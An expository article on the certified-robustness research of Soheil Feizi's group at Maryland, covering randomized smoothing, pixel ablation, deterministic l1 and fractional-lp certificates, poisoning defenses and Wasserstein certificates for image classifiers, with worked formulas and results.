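# Certified defenses beyond norm balls: the work of Soheil Feizi's group at the University of Maryland

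## Robustness certificates and the Maryland group that extended them

A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that no attack of a stated kind and size can change a machine-learning model's answer on a given input. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, and most certificates cover only small changes to pixel values. From 2019, Soheil Feizi, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, worked with his doctoral students Alexander Levine, Aounon Kumar and Wenxiao Wang on certificates for other attacks, such as a sticker on a road sign or false examples in a training set. Most of their methods run a model on many altered versions of the input, or train many models on different parts of the data, then take a vote and calculate how many votes an attacker could change.

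### Adversarial examples and broken defenses

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered so that a model misclassifies it while a person still recognizes it. DARPA (2019), the research agency of the US Department of Defense, describes an altered stop sign that a classifier classified as a 45 mph speed limit sign, though any driver would still understand it. A neural network's class scores vary fairly smoothly with the pixels, so an attacker who has the network can find such an input by calculating which small change lowers the correct class's score fastest, making that change, and repeating.

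To study this, researchers fix a threat model, a precise statement of what the attacker may change and by how much. The usual choice is an l_p ball, the set of all inputs whose difference from the original, measured by an l_p norm, stays under a fixed size. The l_1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels. The l_2 norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the l_∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any pixel. If an attacker brightens one pixel by 0.3 and another by 0.4, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), the three norms are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4. Li, Xie and Li (2020) explain in *SoK*, a survey of certified robustness, that work on certificates mostly assumes the strongest attacker, who knows the whole model, including its parameters.

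The inventors of early defenses tested them against known attacks and found that most of the attacks failed. Stronger attacks then defeated many of these defenses, as Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) recount in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. A failed attack shows only that one search procedure found no adversarial example among practically endless candidates, and the next attacker can study the defense and build a better search. For example, Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, cite an attack by Chiang and colleagues on what had been the leading practical defense against small square stickers. The attack cut the defense's accuracy to 14% on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

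Adversarial training, which adds freshly computed adversarial examples to the training data, held up better than most defenses. *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), a DARPA call for research proposals, describes a narrower weakness in this method, which protects only against changes measured in the metric that the defender chose beforehand. Attacks that work in another metric still get through.

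### What a certificate proves

A certificate is a proof that, for one input, no attack within the threat model changes the model's answer. It therefore covers even attacks that nobody has invented yet. The certified radius is the largest attack size for which the proof holds on that input. Li and colleagues point out that attack experiments and certificates err in opposite directions. An attack experiment can overestimate robustness because the attack may miss an adversarial example, while a certificate can underestimate it because the proof may be looser than necessary.

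Take a made-up test set of five images:

| Image | Model's answer | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| A | correct | 1.4 |
| B | correct | 0.8 |
| C | correct | 0.3 |
| D | correct | none |
| E | wrong | 1.0 |

Clean accuracy, the share of unattacked test inputs that the model classifies correctly, is four out of five, or 80%. Certified accuracy is the share of images that are both classified correctly and certified at a given attack size. It is 60% at size 0.25 (A, B and C), 40% at 0.5, and 20% at 1.0 (only A). Median certified robustness, the largest attack size at which certified accuracy is at least 50%, is 0.3.

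Readers of such tables tend to misjudge images D and E. D has no certificate, but an attack on D may not exist. E has a valid certificate for a wrong answer, so no attack smaller than 1.0 can change that answer. Levine and Feizi warn in their patch paper that a guarantee of robustness is not a guarantee of correctness, and that users may trust a certified system too much.

Exact methods settle every case, either proving robustness or establishing that an adversarial example exists. For neural networks this problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves all instances in reasonable time. Cohen and colleagues reported in 2019 that exact methods had not gone beyond networks with about 100,000 activations (the intermediate numbers a network computes), and that no approximate method that analyzed the network directly could handle an ImageNet classifier. Randomized smoothing could handle one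 because it treats the network as a black box.

### Randomized smoothing step by step

Randomized smoothing classifies many randomly altered copies of an input and returns the most common answer. Lecuyer and colleagues first used it to train a certified ImageNet classifier, and Cohen and colleagues then gave the version that later work takes as its starting point. It runs as follows:

1. Make many copies of the image and add independent Gaussian noise, with standard deviation σ, to every pixel of every copy.
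2. Run the base classifier, an ordinary neural network, on each copy.
3. Return the class with the most votes, or abstain if its lead could easily be chance.
4. For a certificate, draw a fresh and much larger batch of noisy copies and count how often the top class wins. From that count, compute a lower bound on p1, the probability that the base classifier picks the top class under noise, and an upper bound on p2, the probability of the runner-up.

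The smoothed classifier's answer then stays the same for every change whose l_2 norm is below

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p1) − Φ⁻¹(p2)).

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, which converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For σ = 0.5, p1 = 0.99 and p2 = 0.01, Φ⁻¹(p1) is 2.326 and Φ⁻¹(p2) is −2.326. The certified radius is a quarter of their difference of 4.653, or about 1.16. An l_2 budget of 1.0 lets an attacker change one pixel by the full 255 brightness levels, 100 pixels by 25 levels each, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each.

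The formula works because the distributions of noisy copies of an image and of a slightly changed image largely overlap. Suppose there are two classes and the attacker shifts the image by δ. Among all base classifiers that give the top class probability p1 at the original image, the shift does the most damage to one with a flat decision boundary perpendicular to δ. Its probability for the top class becomes Φ(Φ⁻¹(p1) − ‖δ‖/σ), where ‖δ‖ is the l_2 size of the change. This stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p1), which is again 1.16 for σ = 0.5 and p1 = 0.99. The argument assumes nothing about the network, so it applies to networks of any size.

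Nobody can compute p1 exactly for a neural network, so step 4 uses bounds. If 99,100 of 100,000 noisy copies vote for the top class, the observed share is 0.991 and the lower bound at 99.9% confidence is about 0.99, the figure used above. Cohen and colleagues set the upper bound on p2 to the remainder, here 0.01. The certificate is therefore probabilistic, with at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong for a given image. The sample size also limits the radius, because even if all n copies agree, the lower bound on p1 is only 0.001^(1/n). With σ = 0.5, the largest possible radius is about 0.75 for 100 copies, 1.23 for 1,000 and 1.91 for 100,000. Certifying one ImageNet picture with 100,000 copies took 110 seconds on the hardware of the time.

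More noise permits larger radii but destroys more of the picture, even though the base classifier trains on noisy images. The 2019 ImageNet results show how steep the price was:

| l_2 radius | Best σ | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

Cohen and colleagues also proved that, given only the base classifier's vote probabilities, no certificate can cover anything beyond the l_2 ball of radius R. Gaussian noise therefore certifies only an l_2 ball, and a defender facing a differently shaped set of attacks has to alter the input in some other way.

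### Attacks that an l_p ball describes badly

A sticker is the clearest example. Levine and Feizi's patch paper cites an attack that reduced ImageNet accuracy to 0% with a 42 × 42 pixel square on a 299 × 299 image, less than 2% of the picture. Repainting that square from black to white changes 1,764 pixels by the full range. Counting a single color channel, that is an l_2 distance of √1,764, or 42, while the certificates in the table above had become rare by radius 3. Even if someone could certify a ball that large, it would be the wrong remedy, because it would also contain every way of repainting 1,764 pixels scattered across the image, which a sticker cannot do. The defender needs a proof that covers any change inside one square, which is a much smaller and oddly shaped set.

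If a white vertical line, one pixel wide and 20 pixels tall, moves one pixel to the right on a black background, 20 pixels go from white to black and another 20 from black to white. The l_2 distance is √40, about 6.3, and the l_∞ distance is at its maximum of 1, yet a person sees the same line. Moving the line ten pixels gives the same two distances, so neither norm distinguishes a slight shift from a large one. *Wasserstein Smoothing* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) instead uses the Wasserstein distance, which multiplies the amount of brightness moved by how far it travels, so the ten-pixel move is ten times as large as the one-pixel move.

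Data poisoning, in which an attacker changes a model's training data to change its later answers, fits norm balls even less well, because the image the model finally classifies may be at distance zero from the original. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) measure the attack by the number of training examples the attacker inserts or removes, whatever those examples contain. They contrast this with an attempt by Weber and colleagues to put an l_2 ball around a whole training set. On 13,007 images of handwritten digits, the largest certificate from that approach covered a distortion equivalent to two pixels across the entire set, which is too little to constrain an attacker. The certificate is so small partly because guarantees from added noise weaken as the number of dimensions grows.

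### The people, the papers and the money

According to a conference biography, AI Engineer's *Soheil Feizi*, Feizi received his doctorate from MIT in 2016, did postdoctoral research at Stanford, and joined Maryland in 2018. His group there is the Reliable AI Lab. Levine, who graduated in 2023, did most of the early work on images and wrote the first poisoning defense with Feizi. Kumar graduated the same year. He studied the limits of noise in high dimensions, then agents, and in 2023 filters for altered prompts sent to language models. Wang, who received a doctorate in 2025 according to Reliable AI Lab's *The Lab & Beyond*, took over the work on poisoning. Keivan Rezaei and Atoosa Malemir Chegini, both current students, have also contributed to that work.

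The main papers up to 2022 are these:

- **October 2019:** *Wasserstein Smoothing*, by Levine and Feizi, on brightness that an attacker moves between pixels.
- **2020:** Levine and Feizi's randomized ablation, which deletes most pixels instead of adding noise to them and covers attacks on a limited number of pixels anywhere in the image.
- **February 2020:** Levine and Feizi's defense against adversarial patches, regions of bounded size in which the attacker may set every pixel freely.
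- **2020:** a paper by Kumar, Levine, Tom Goldstein and Feizi on what high dimensions do to randomized smoothing.
- **2020:** *Deep Partition Aggregation*, by Levine and Feizi, which trains separate classifiers on disjoint parts of the training set.
- **March 2021:** *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for L_1 Certified Robustness* (2021), in which Levine and Feizi replace random sampling with a full count of cases for an l_1 threat model.
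- **June 2021:** *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021), on agents whose observations an attacker manipulates.
- **February 2022:** Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, on overlapping training subsets that tolerate more poison.

Some of the group's work on unusual attacks came without a proof. In 2021 Cassidy Laidlaw, Sahil Singla and Feizi trained classifiers against changes that are small by a neural network's estimate of human perception. According to their abstract, reproduced in TRAILS's *Soheil Feizi*, the classifiers were more than twice as accurate as the next best model against five kinds of attack combined, none of which had been used in training. The evidence for this broad protection is experimental, as it was for the broken defenses.

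The patch and partition papers list the same core funding from a National Science Foundation CAREER award, a Simons fellowship on the foundations of deep learning, a grant from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and DARPA. One of the DARPA numbers, HR001119S0026, is the number of the GARD call. The call ruled out research that only answered specific attacks, and it listed poisoned datasets and stickers on street signs among the threats defenses should consider. The problems the group studied closely match that list.

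By 2026 certification was a smaller part of the lab's work. On the lab's home page, *Reliable & Trustworthy AI*, Feizi lists six themes: robustness, interpretability, the detection and provenance of AI-generated content, machine unlearning (removing knowledge from a trained model), reliable agents, and the capabilities and limits of foundation models. Provable defenses appear under robustness, next to practical ones, and the stated scope now runs from vision to language and multi-agent systems.

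## Choosing between adding noise and deleting parts of the input

The Maryland group proved in 2020 that changing the shape of the noise used for l_2 balls gains almost nothing for l_p balls with p above 2, including l_∞. The group's most useful image certificates come from other operations, such as deleting pixels or rounding their values coarsely.

### Why added noise works badly in high dimensions

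In *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) consider an image with d coordinates, one for each color channel of each pixel. The defender draws noise independently for each coordinate from one symmetric distribution with standard deviation σ. For fixed σ and fixed vote probabilities, the largest l_p radius that any such noise can certify shrinks as 1/d^(1/2 − 1/p). At p = 2 the exponent is zero, so this limit does not depend on the size of the image. For l_∞ the radius shrinks as 1/√d.

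The standard certificate depends on the classifier only through its vote probability, as *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) points out, so one bad classifier with the same probabilities is enough to cap the radius:

1. Put the image at the origin. Take a base classifier that adds up all the coordinates of a noisy copy and uses nothing else. It returns class one if the sum is at most s1 and class two if the sum is at least s2, with the thresholds set so that the two classes have probabilities p1 and p2.
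2. The attacker adds a small amount ε to every coordinate. The sum moves by εd, but the l_p size of the change is only εd^(1/p).
3. Because the noise is symmetric, class two draws level once the sum has moved by (s1 + s2)/2. No certificate can therefore exceed (s1 + s2)/(2d^(1 − 1/p)).
4. The thresholds cannot lie far out. The variances of independent noise add up, so the noise in the sum has standard deviation σ√d. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often any random quantity strays far from its mean, then gives s1 ≤ σ√d/√(2(1 − p1)) and s2 ≤ σ√d/√(2p2).

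Putting step 4 into step 3 gives

r ≤ σ/(2√2 · d^(1/2 − 1/p)) × (1/√(1 − p1) + 1/√p2).

Random noise mostly cancels in the sum, so its spread grows only as √d, while the attacker's changes all shift the sum in the same direction, so their total grows as d.

Gaussian noise already achieves this rate. A change of at most r in every coordinate has an l_2 size of at most r√d, so dividing an l_2 radius by √d gives a valid l_∞ radius. Take the earlier example, with σ = 0.5, p1 = 0.99, p2 = 0.01 and an l_2 radius of 1.16. CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 color photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 coordinates per image, and a standard ImageNet picture has 150,528. In brightness levels out of 255, the formulas give:

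| l_∞ radius | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Certified with Gaussian noise | 5.3 | 0.76 |
| Upper limit for any independent symmetric noise | 16 | 2.3 |
| Upper limit for uniform noise | 0.14 | 0.003 |

Pixels in an image file change in whole levels. An l_∞ radius of 0.76 levels therefore covers only the unaltered picture.

The last row comes from a separate, stricter theorem. Uniform noise between −b and b spreads the noisy copies evenly over a cube. If the attacker shifts every coordinate by ε, the old and new cubes share only a fraction (1 − ε/2b)^d of their volume, which falls quickly when d is in the thousands. A classifier that returns class one in the part unique to the old cube and class two in the part unique to the new one changes its answer once that fraction falls to one half. The radius therefore stays below 2b/d^(1 − 1/p), however large the majority in the vote. For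 noise spread evenly over an l_1 ball of radius b, the limit is 2b/d for every p. For the cube at p = 1, the limit is 2b regardless of dimension, and the group's l_1 certificates build on that exception.

Because the theorem assumes fixed vote probabilities, a different noise shape could still compensate for the loss from dimension if it raised p1 enough. Kumar and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 classifiers on several noise shapes and found that p1 depended on the variance of the noise and hardly at all on its shape. Raising the resolution is more promising, since a larger image encodes its content redundantly and should tolerate more noise. When they compared versions of CIFAR-10 at 8, 16 and 32 pixels a side, the gain in p1 outweighed the loss from dimension at the lowest noise level. But between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, where the larger images come with a harder task, the l_∞ radius fell almost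 as fast as the formula predicts.

### Attempts to get around the limit

The theorem assumes that the noise has the same scale everywhere, that it does not depend on the input, and that the certificate uses only p1 and p2. Later work has relaxed each assumption.

Hong, Kundu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization*, give each pixel its own noise scale, for example less noise at the center of the image than at the edges. They report certified accuracy up to 182.6% higher than earlier methods at large radii. The guaranteed l_p radius is still the usual formula multiplied by the smallest scale, and for l_∞ with Gaussian noise the factor 1/√d remains. The certified region extends further in the noisier pixels, but an attacker can choose the direction in which it is thinnest. The most adaptive variant computes the scales from the clean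 image and assumes they also apply to the attacked one, but a deployed classifier receives only the attacked image.

Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) address that problem in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*. A second smoothed classifier picks the noise level for each input, and its own certificate proves that the choice stays the same within some radius. The overall certified radius is the smaller of the two classifiers' radii, and their error probabilities add. On CIFAR-10, the method certified 20% more images (in relative terms) at l_2 radius 0.75 than earlier input-dependent methods, but needed about 60% more computation at inference. These are l_2 certificates, so converting them to l_∞ still divides the radius by √d.

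Another idea is to smooth in fewer dimensions. Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing*, split an image into two interleaved half-size images, smooth each separately and add the votes. They present this as a remedy for a limit due to Wu and colleagues, under which even the l_2 radius falls as 1/√d, but for Gaussian noise with fixed σ the limit does not fall. It is 5/√d times the radius of a ball that holds a given share of the noise, and that radius grows as √d. The plotted decline comes from setting σ to 1/√d. If the classifiers were as sure about each half as about the whole image, the split would increase the certified radius by a constant factor of √2, from 1.16 to about 1.6.

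In *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing*, Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues (2022) argue that the limits come from the certificates rather than from smoothing itself. The standard certificate uses only two vote probabilities, which don't show how the decision boundary curves, so its proof has to assume the worst possible curve. They tested three CIFAR-10 models trained with uniform noise and found that for nearly half of the correctly classified images, the top class gained votes when the noise spread slightly wider. This cannot happen where the standard certificate is tight, so those images were more robust than their certificates showed. Probing the classifier with many different noise distributions at certification time would recover the missing radius to any precision, but in general their proof needs a number of distributions that grows exponentially with dimension.

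Constraining the network is a way to use more information with less computation. *SPLITZ* (2024) limits how quickly the output of the network's first half can change with its input, and adds noise only in the second half. At l_2 radius 1.0 on CIFAR-10, this certified 43.2% of images, compared with 22.0% for the original Gaussian method. Unlike the original method, it does not provide a certificate for an arbitrary, unmodified classifier.

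The usual formula for the certified radius fails if it counts only the noisy copies on which the classifier is confident, because it needs votes as a share of all copies. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) shows this with a one-dimensional example. With σ = 1 and a filter that keeps only copies above 90% confidence, an input 0.1 from the decision boundary gets a "certified" radius of 0.19. Using the share of all copies gives the correct radius, 0.1. The paper also reports label changes inside the radii that counting only confident copies produced for a published confidence filter.

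None of this work has made added noise a practical way to get l_∞ certificates of useful size for large images. Deleting parts of the input works much better than adding noise against attacks that change only a few pixels.

### Randomized ablation for attacks on a few pixels

In a sparse attack, the attacker can change up to ρ pixels anywhere in the image to any color. The number of changed pixels is called the l_0 distance. Adding noise to every pixel works poorly against this attack, because noise mild enough to leave the image recognizable barely affects a pixel that has gone from black to white. In *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, Levine and Feizi (2019) delete most of the image instead. Their method keeps k randomly chosen pixels and ablates the rest, which means replacing them with a marker for "no information". It then classifies what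 remains and takes a vote over thousands of such draws.

The proof is short. If none of the k kept pixels is among those the attacker changed, the ablated copies of the clean and attacked images are identical, and so are the votes. The attack can therefore alter a vote only when at least one attacked pixel survives the ablation, which happens with probability

Δ = 1 − C(d − ρ, k)/C(d, k).

Here d is the number of pixels and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. An attack on ρ pixels can change any class's vote share by at most Δ, so a top class with a share above 0.5 + Δ keeps its majority.

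MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels per image. With k = 45 kept pixels, the probability that the first attacked pixel is not kept is 739/784. If it is not, the probability for the second is 738/783, and so on. For eight attacked pixels the product is 0.622, so Δ is 0.378 and the top class needs more than 87.8% of the votes. For nine attacked pixels it would need more than 91.4%.

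Keeping more pixels makes the base classifier more accurate but also makes an attacked pixel more likely to survive. With k = 100 and eight attacked pixels, Δ is 0.67, so even a unanimous vote proves nothing. The best compromise on MNIST was k = 40 or 45. The results at the best settings were:

| | Pixels kept | Accuracy of an ordinary network | Accuracy with ablation | Median certified robustness |
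|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 45 of 784 | 99% | 97% | 8 pixels |
| CIFAR-10 | 75 of 1,024 | 93% | 78% | 7 pixels |
| ImageNet | 1,000 of 50,176 | 76% | 61% | 16 pixels |

A network can classify 61% of ImageNet photographs correctly from 2% of their pixels. As long as k is a small share of the image, Δ depends almost entirely on that share and on ρ. A larger image therefore does not reduce the number of pixels a certificate can cover, although 16 pixels are a smaller part of a larger image.

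Lee and colleagues had published another l_0 certificate the same year. They kept each pixel with a fixed probability and otherwise replaced it with a random value. Their median certificate covered 4 pixels on MNIST and one color channel of one pixel on ImageNet, where they counted each channel separately. Unlike deletion, random replacement doesn't show the network which pixels are real. Levine and Feizi estimated how much information about an ImageNet-sized image each method preserves when both certify one altered value from the same vote share. Assuming for simplicity that all images are equally likely, they found about 116,000 bits for deletion and about 51,000 for random replacement.

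The marker for a deleted pixel therefore has to differ from any color. For a gray value s between 0 and 1, the network receives the pair (s, 1 − s). For a deleted pixel it receives (0, 0), which no gray value can produce. Filling the deleted pixels with the average gray of the training set worked nearly as well, lowering the MNIST median from 8 pixels to 7. Few real pixels have exactly that shade, so the network can still recognize most of the gaps.

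The paper also reports an attack on its MNIST classifier, using a search method that needs only the model's outputs. The median successful attack changed 31 pixels, compared with 22 for the best earlier defense and 9 for an ordinary network. The test covered only 275 images because each query required 10,000 evaluations of the base classifier. The true median number of pixels an attacker must change lies between the certified 8 and the 31 found by this attack.

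Keeping randomly scattered pixels suits a defense against an attacker who can edit the image file. It suits stickers poorly, because with 1,000 random pixels kept, at least one would almost always fall inside the 42 × 42 square from the previous section. Against stickers, the group instead keeps one connected strip or block of the image. Different parts of one input can also be randomized in different ways. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) gives a single certificate for inputs with both continuous and discrete parts.

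### Deterministic certificates for l_1 attacks

Noise and random ablation both rely on sampling, which takes a lot of computation and has a small error rate. According to *RRISE* (2026), sampling takes over 1,500 GPU-hours for 50,000 ImageNet images. *RRISE* reduces this by training a second network to predict the vote shares and then calibrating its predictions, so its guarantee is still probabilistic. Derandomization gives an exact certificate by replacing random samples with a fixed set of cases and counting all of them.

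*Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for L_1 Certified Robustness* certifies robustness in the l_1 norm with an operation that Levine and Feizi call splitting noise. The method scales every coordinate to lie between 0 and 1, then draws a divider for it uniformly between 0 and 2λ, where λ is at least 0.5 and sets the strength of the noise. If the divider lands between 0 and 1, it splits that range in two, and the coordinate moves to the midpoint of the part it is in. For example, a value of 0.3 becomes 0.4 with a divider at 0.8, and 0.6 with a divider at 0.2. If the divider lands above 1, the value becomes 0.5 and carries no information about the original.

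If the attacker changes a coordinate by δ, its rounded value changes only if the divider falls between the old and new values, which has probability δ/(2λ). The chance that any rounded value changes is at most the sum of these probabilities over all coordinates, or the l_1 size of the attack divided by 2λ. Each class's average score can change by at most that much, so the certified radius is λ times the top class's lead over the runner-up. With λ = 6.06, the strongest setting tested, a lead of 0.66 certifies a radius of 4. That radius covers attacks that change four color values from 0 to 255, or 1,020 values by one level each.

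Adding up probabilities in this way is valid even if the dividers are not independent, which makes derandomization possible. Independent dividers would have too many combinations to evaluate. Levine and Feizi instead fix a list of offsets when they train the classifier and move all the dividers together, wrapping around at 2λ, so a single number determines every divider. Because image files have 255 brightness steps, that number has only 2λ × 255 distinct settings, or about 3,090 for λ = 6.06. The program evaluates all of them to get the exact average. Without the offsets, all the dividers could land above 1 together, which would turn the whole picture gray.

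This shortcut does not work with ordinary uniform noise. For example, suppose a classifier for two-pixel images returns class one when the first pixel exceeds the second by more than 0.4. Adding the same random amount to both pixels never changes their difference, so the image (0.8, 0.2) always gets class one and the image (0.6, 0.4) never does. The score for class one therefore drops from 1 to 0 between two images whose l_1 distance is only 0.4. The valid certificate for independent noise of the same strength (λ = 0.5) would allow a change of at most 0.4.

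On CIFAR-10, the deterministic method certified 36% of images at radius 4 and 63% at radius 1, compared with 27% and 60% for the previous best, the uniform-noise method of Yang and colleagues. Certifying an image at the strongest noise setting took 0.41 seconds instead of 13.44. The improvement came mainly from removing the sampling error at moderate noise and from having a single "no information" value at high noise, where uniform noise produces a wide range of meaningless values that the network has to learn to ignore. The model with the best result at radius 4 classified only 55% of clean images correctly.

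### Fractional l_p attacks

*Provable Adversarial Robustness for Fractional Lp Threat Models* (Levine and Feizi, 2022) extends the method to p between 0 and 1. The size of an attack is now the sum of |δ|^p over all coordinates. With p = 1/2, changing one value by the full range adds 1 to the sum, and changing one by a hundredth of the range adds 0.1. Spreading a change thinly over many pixels therefore makes the sum larger, and as p approaches 0 the sum approaches the number of altered values. This threat model could describe an attacker who repaints a few pixels and slightly disturbs their neighbors.

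With splitting noise, the chance of separating two values grows in proportion to their difference δ, up to a maximum. The fractional version also randomizes the spacing of the dividers. The closer the dividers are, the more similar the values they can separate. A suitable mixture of spacings makes the chance of separation equal to δ^p/α. A larger α removes more of the image and allows larger certificates.

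Derandomizing this is harder because the cases no longer have equal probabilities. Levine and Feizi use an integer program to find a list of 1,000α equally weighted cases whose chance of separation is close to δ^p/α. The match is approximate, but the certificate is still exact because the chance never exceeds that target. The largest α in the main tests is 18, which requires 18,000 evaluations, compared with the usual 100,000 samples.

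A defender could also derive a fractional certificate from an l_1 certificate by standard inequalities, and that is the baseline. The CIFAR-10 results, with clean accuracy in brackets, were:

| Threat model | Radius | Derived from l_1 | Direct method |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1/2 | 40 | 29% (50%) | 42% (60%) |
| p = 1/3 | 720 | 6% (50%) | 21% (64%) |

The radii make the certified changes look much larger than they are. At radius r, the sizes of the changes, each raised to the power p, can add up to at most r^p. A radius of 720 at p = 1/3 therefore gives a limit of 8.96, enough to change eight color values completely. The method also scales to ImageNet, where one model certified many images at a radius close to 80 for p = 1/2, with clean accuracy above 50%.

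The practical value of the fractional l_p defense is less clear. The group acknowledges that nobody had yet used fractional l_p attacks in practice and that the defense covers a narrow threat model. At p = 0, the method becomes a deterministic form of pixel ablation, which certifies somewhat less than the random form but runs far faster. The group had already applied the same idea to training data in *Deep Partition Aggregation*.

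The method cannot handle p above 1, because its proof requires a distance measure that either grows in proportion to the change in the input or rises steeply for small changes and then levels off. Levine and Feizi therefore left open the problem of deterministic l_2 certificates at ImageNet scale. *LipNeXt* (2026) pursues deterministic guarantees without smoothing by limiting how fast the network's output can change with its input. It does this in models with billions of parameters, but the developer has to build the network for this purpose from the start.

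## Certifying a classifier when the attacker moves brightness between pixels

In October 2019, Levine and Feizi published the first certificate for an attacker who moves brightness from one pixel to another. They took an existing l_1 certificate for pixel values and applied it to the amounts of brightness that flow between neighboring pixels.

### The distance and the attack

The 1-Wasserstein distance treats a grayscale image as piles of brightness, one per pixel, each divided by the total so that they add up to 1. A transport plan for turning image x into image x′ specifies how much brightness, Π_ij, moves from pixel i to pixel j. The distance between the images is the smallest sum of Π_ij · d_ij over all pairs of pixels that any plan can achieve, where d_ij is the distance between pixels i and j. Moving 10% of the brightness by one pixel gives a distance of 0.1, and shifting a whole digit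 by one pixel gives a distance of 1. *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues, 2022) later applied the same distance to whole data distributions.

*Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations* (Wong, Schmidt and Kolter, 2019) introduced this threat model and an attack for it. The attack takes the usual small steps against the classifier, but after each one it replaces the result with the nearest image inside the allowed distance. Finding that image exactly is slow, because a transport plan for the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit has 614,656 entries. Wong and colleagues therefore used an approximation and let brightness move only within a 5 × 5 window. At a distance of 0.1, their attack cut the accuracy of an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier from 94.7% to 3%. The attack needed a distance of 0.5 to fool an ordinary MNIST classifier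 half the time. Adversarial training raised CIFAR-10 accuracy at distance 0.1 to 76%, but did not provide a proof of robustness.

Wong and colleagues also explained why the usual certificates fail here. Many of them start from the range of values each pixel can take and calculate, layer by layer, the range of every number inside the network. A small Wasserstein budget can empty any one pixel into its neighbors or fill it from them. Every pixel's range therefore runs from its minimum to its maximum, and the ranges in later layers are too wide to prove anything. Randomized smoothing avoids this problem because it uses only the network's outputs.

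### From pixels to flows

The idea is easiest to see in a single row of pixels, such as four pixels with brightness (0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0). The shares of brightness to the right of the three boundaries between pixels are 0.5, 0.2 and 0, and these numbers describe the row completely. They are also flows, because they are the amounts that would have to cross each boundary to build this row if all the brightness started in the first pixel.

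Now suppose an attacker moves 0.1 from the first pixel to the last, which gives (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1). The flows become 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Each has changed by 0.1, so the l_1 distance between the two lists of flows is 0.3. The Wasserstein distance is also 0.3, because 0.1 of the brightness has moved three pixels. In a row of pixels the two distances are always equal, so an l_1 certificate for the flows is also a Wasserstein certificate for the image.

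To smooth the classifier, the defender adds random noise to the flows. If the three noise values are 0.02, −0.01 and 0.03, the first pixel loses 0.02. The second gains that 0.02, plus 0.01 flowing back from the third. The noisy row is (0.48, 0.33, 0.16, 0.03), which still adds up to 1. Larger noise can make some pixels negative, but it never changes the total.

In a two-dimensional image, brightness flows across every boundary between horizontal or vertical neighbors, and an MNIST digit has 1,512 such boundaries. One image now corresponds to many lists of flows, because brightness can circulate around a block of four pixels and leave the image unchanged. Levine and Feizi show that the certificate still holds:

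1. The smallest total flow that turns x into x′ equals the Wasserstein distance, provided that d_ij counts horizontal and vertical steps. A move across several pixels can be split into steps between neighbors at the same cost, and opposite flows across the same boundary cancel. Ling and Okada had proved the main part of this result in 2007.
2. Choose any list of flows that produces x from a fixed reference image. Adding the smallest flow from x to x′ gives a list for x′. The l_1 distance between the two lists is exactly the Wasserstein distance between the images.
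3. The smoothed classifier's vote shares depend on the image and the noise distribution, but not on which list represents the image. An l_1 certificate around the chosen list for x therefore covers every x′ within the radius, since at least one list for x′ lies inside it.

For each noisy copy, the program draws one random number per boundary, subtracts it from the pixel on one side and adds it to the pixel on the other, so the defender doesn't need to calculate the flows of an actual image.

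### The certified radius

The noise comes from a Laplace distribution, whose density at z is proportional to e^(−√2|z|/σ), where σ is the standard deviation. If an attacker changes the flows by a total of ρ, the probability density of any particular noisy copy changes by at most a factor of e^(√2ρ/σ). The top class's vote share p can shrink by no more than this factor, and the combined share of the other classes, 1 − p, can grow by no more than it. The top class therefore keeps its lead as long as

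p/(1 − p) ≥ e^(2√2ρ/σ).

This is the l_1 certificate of Lecuyer and colleagues, applied to flows. One adjustment remains, because Wong and colleagues measure the distance between pixels in a straight line. A diagonal move is √2 times as long when counted in horizontal and vertical steps, so Levine and Feizi divide the radius by √2. The final formula is

R = (σ/4) ln(p/(1 − p)).

For σ = 0.01 and p = 0.995, the ratio p/(1 − p) is 199 and its logarithm is 5.29, so the certified radius is about 0.013. The certificate therefore covers an attacker who moves about 1.3% of the image's brightness by one pixel. An average MNIST digit has about as much brightness as 100 fully white pixels, so this is equivalent to moving the contents of about 1.3 white pixels to neighboring pixels.

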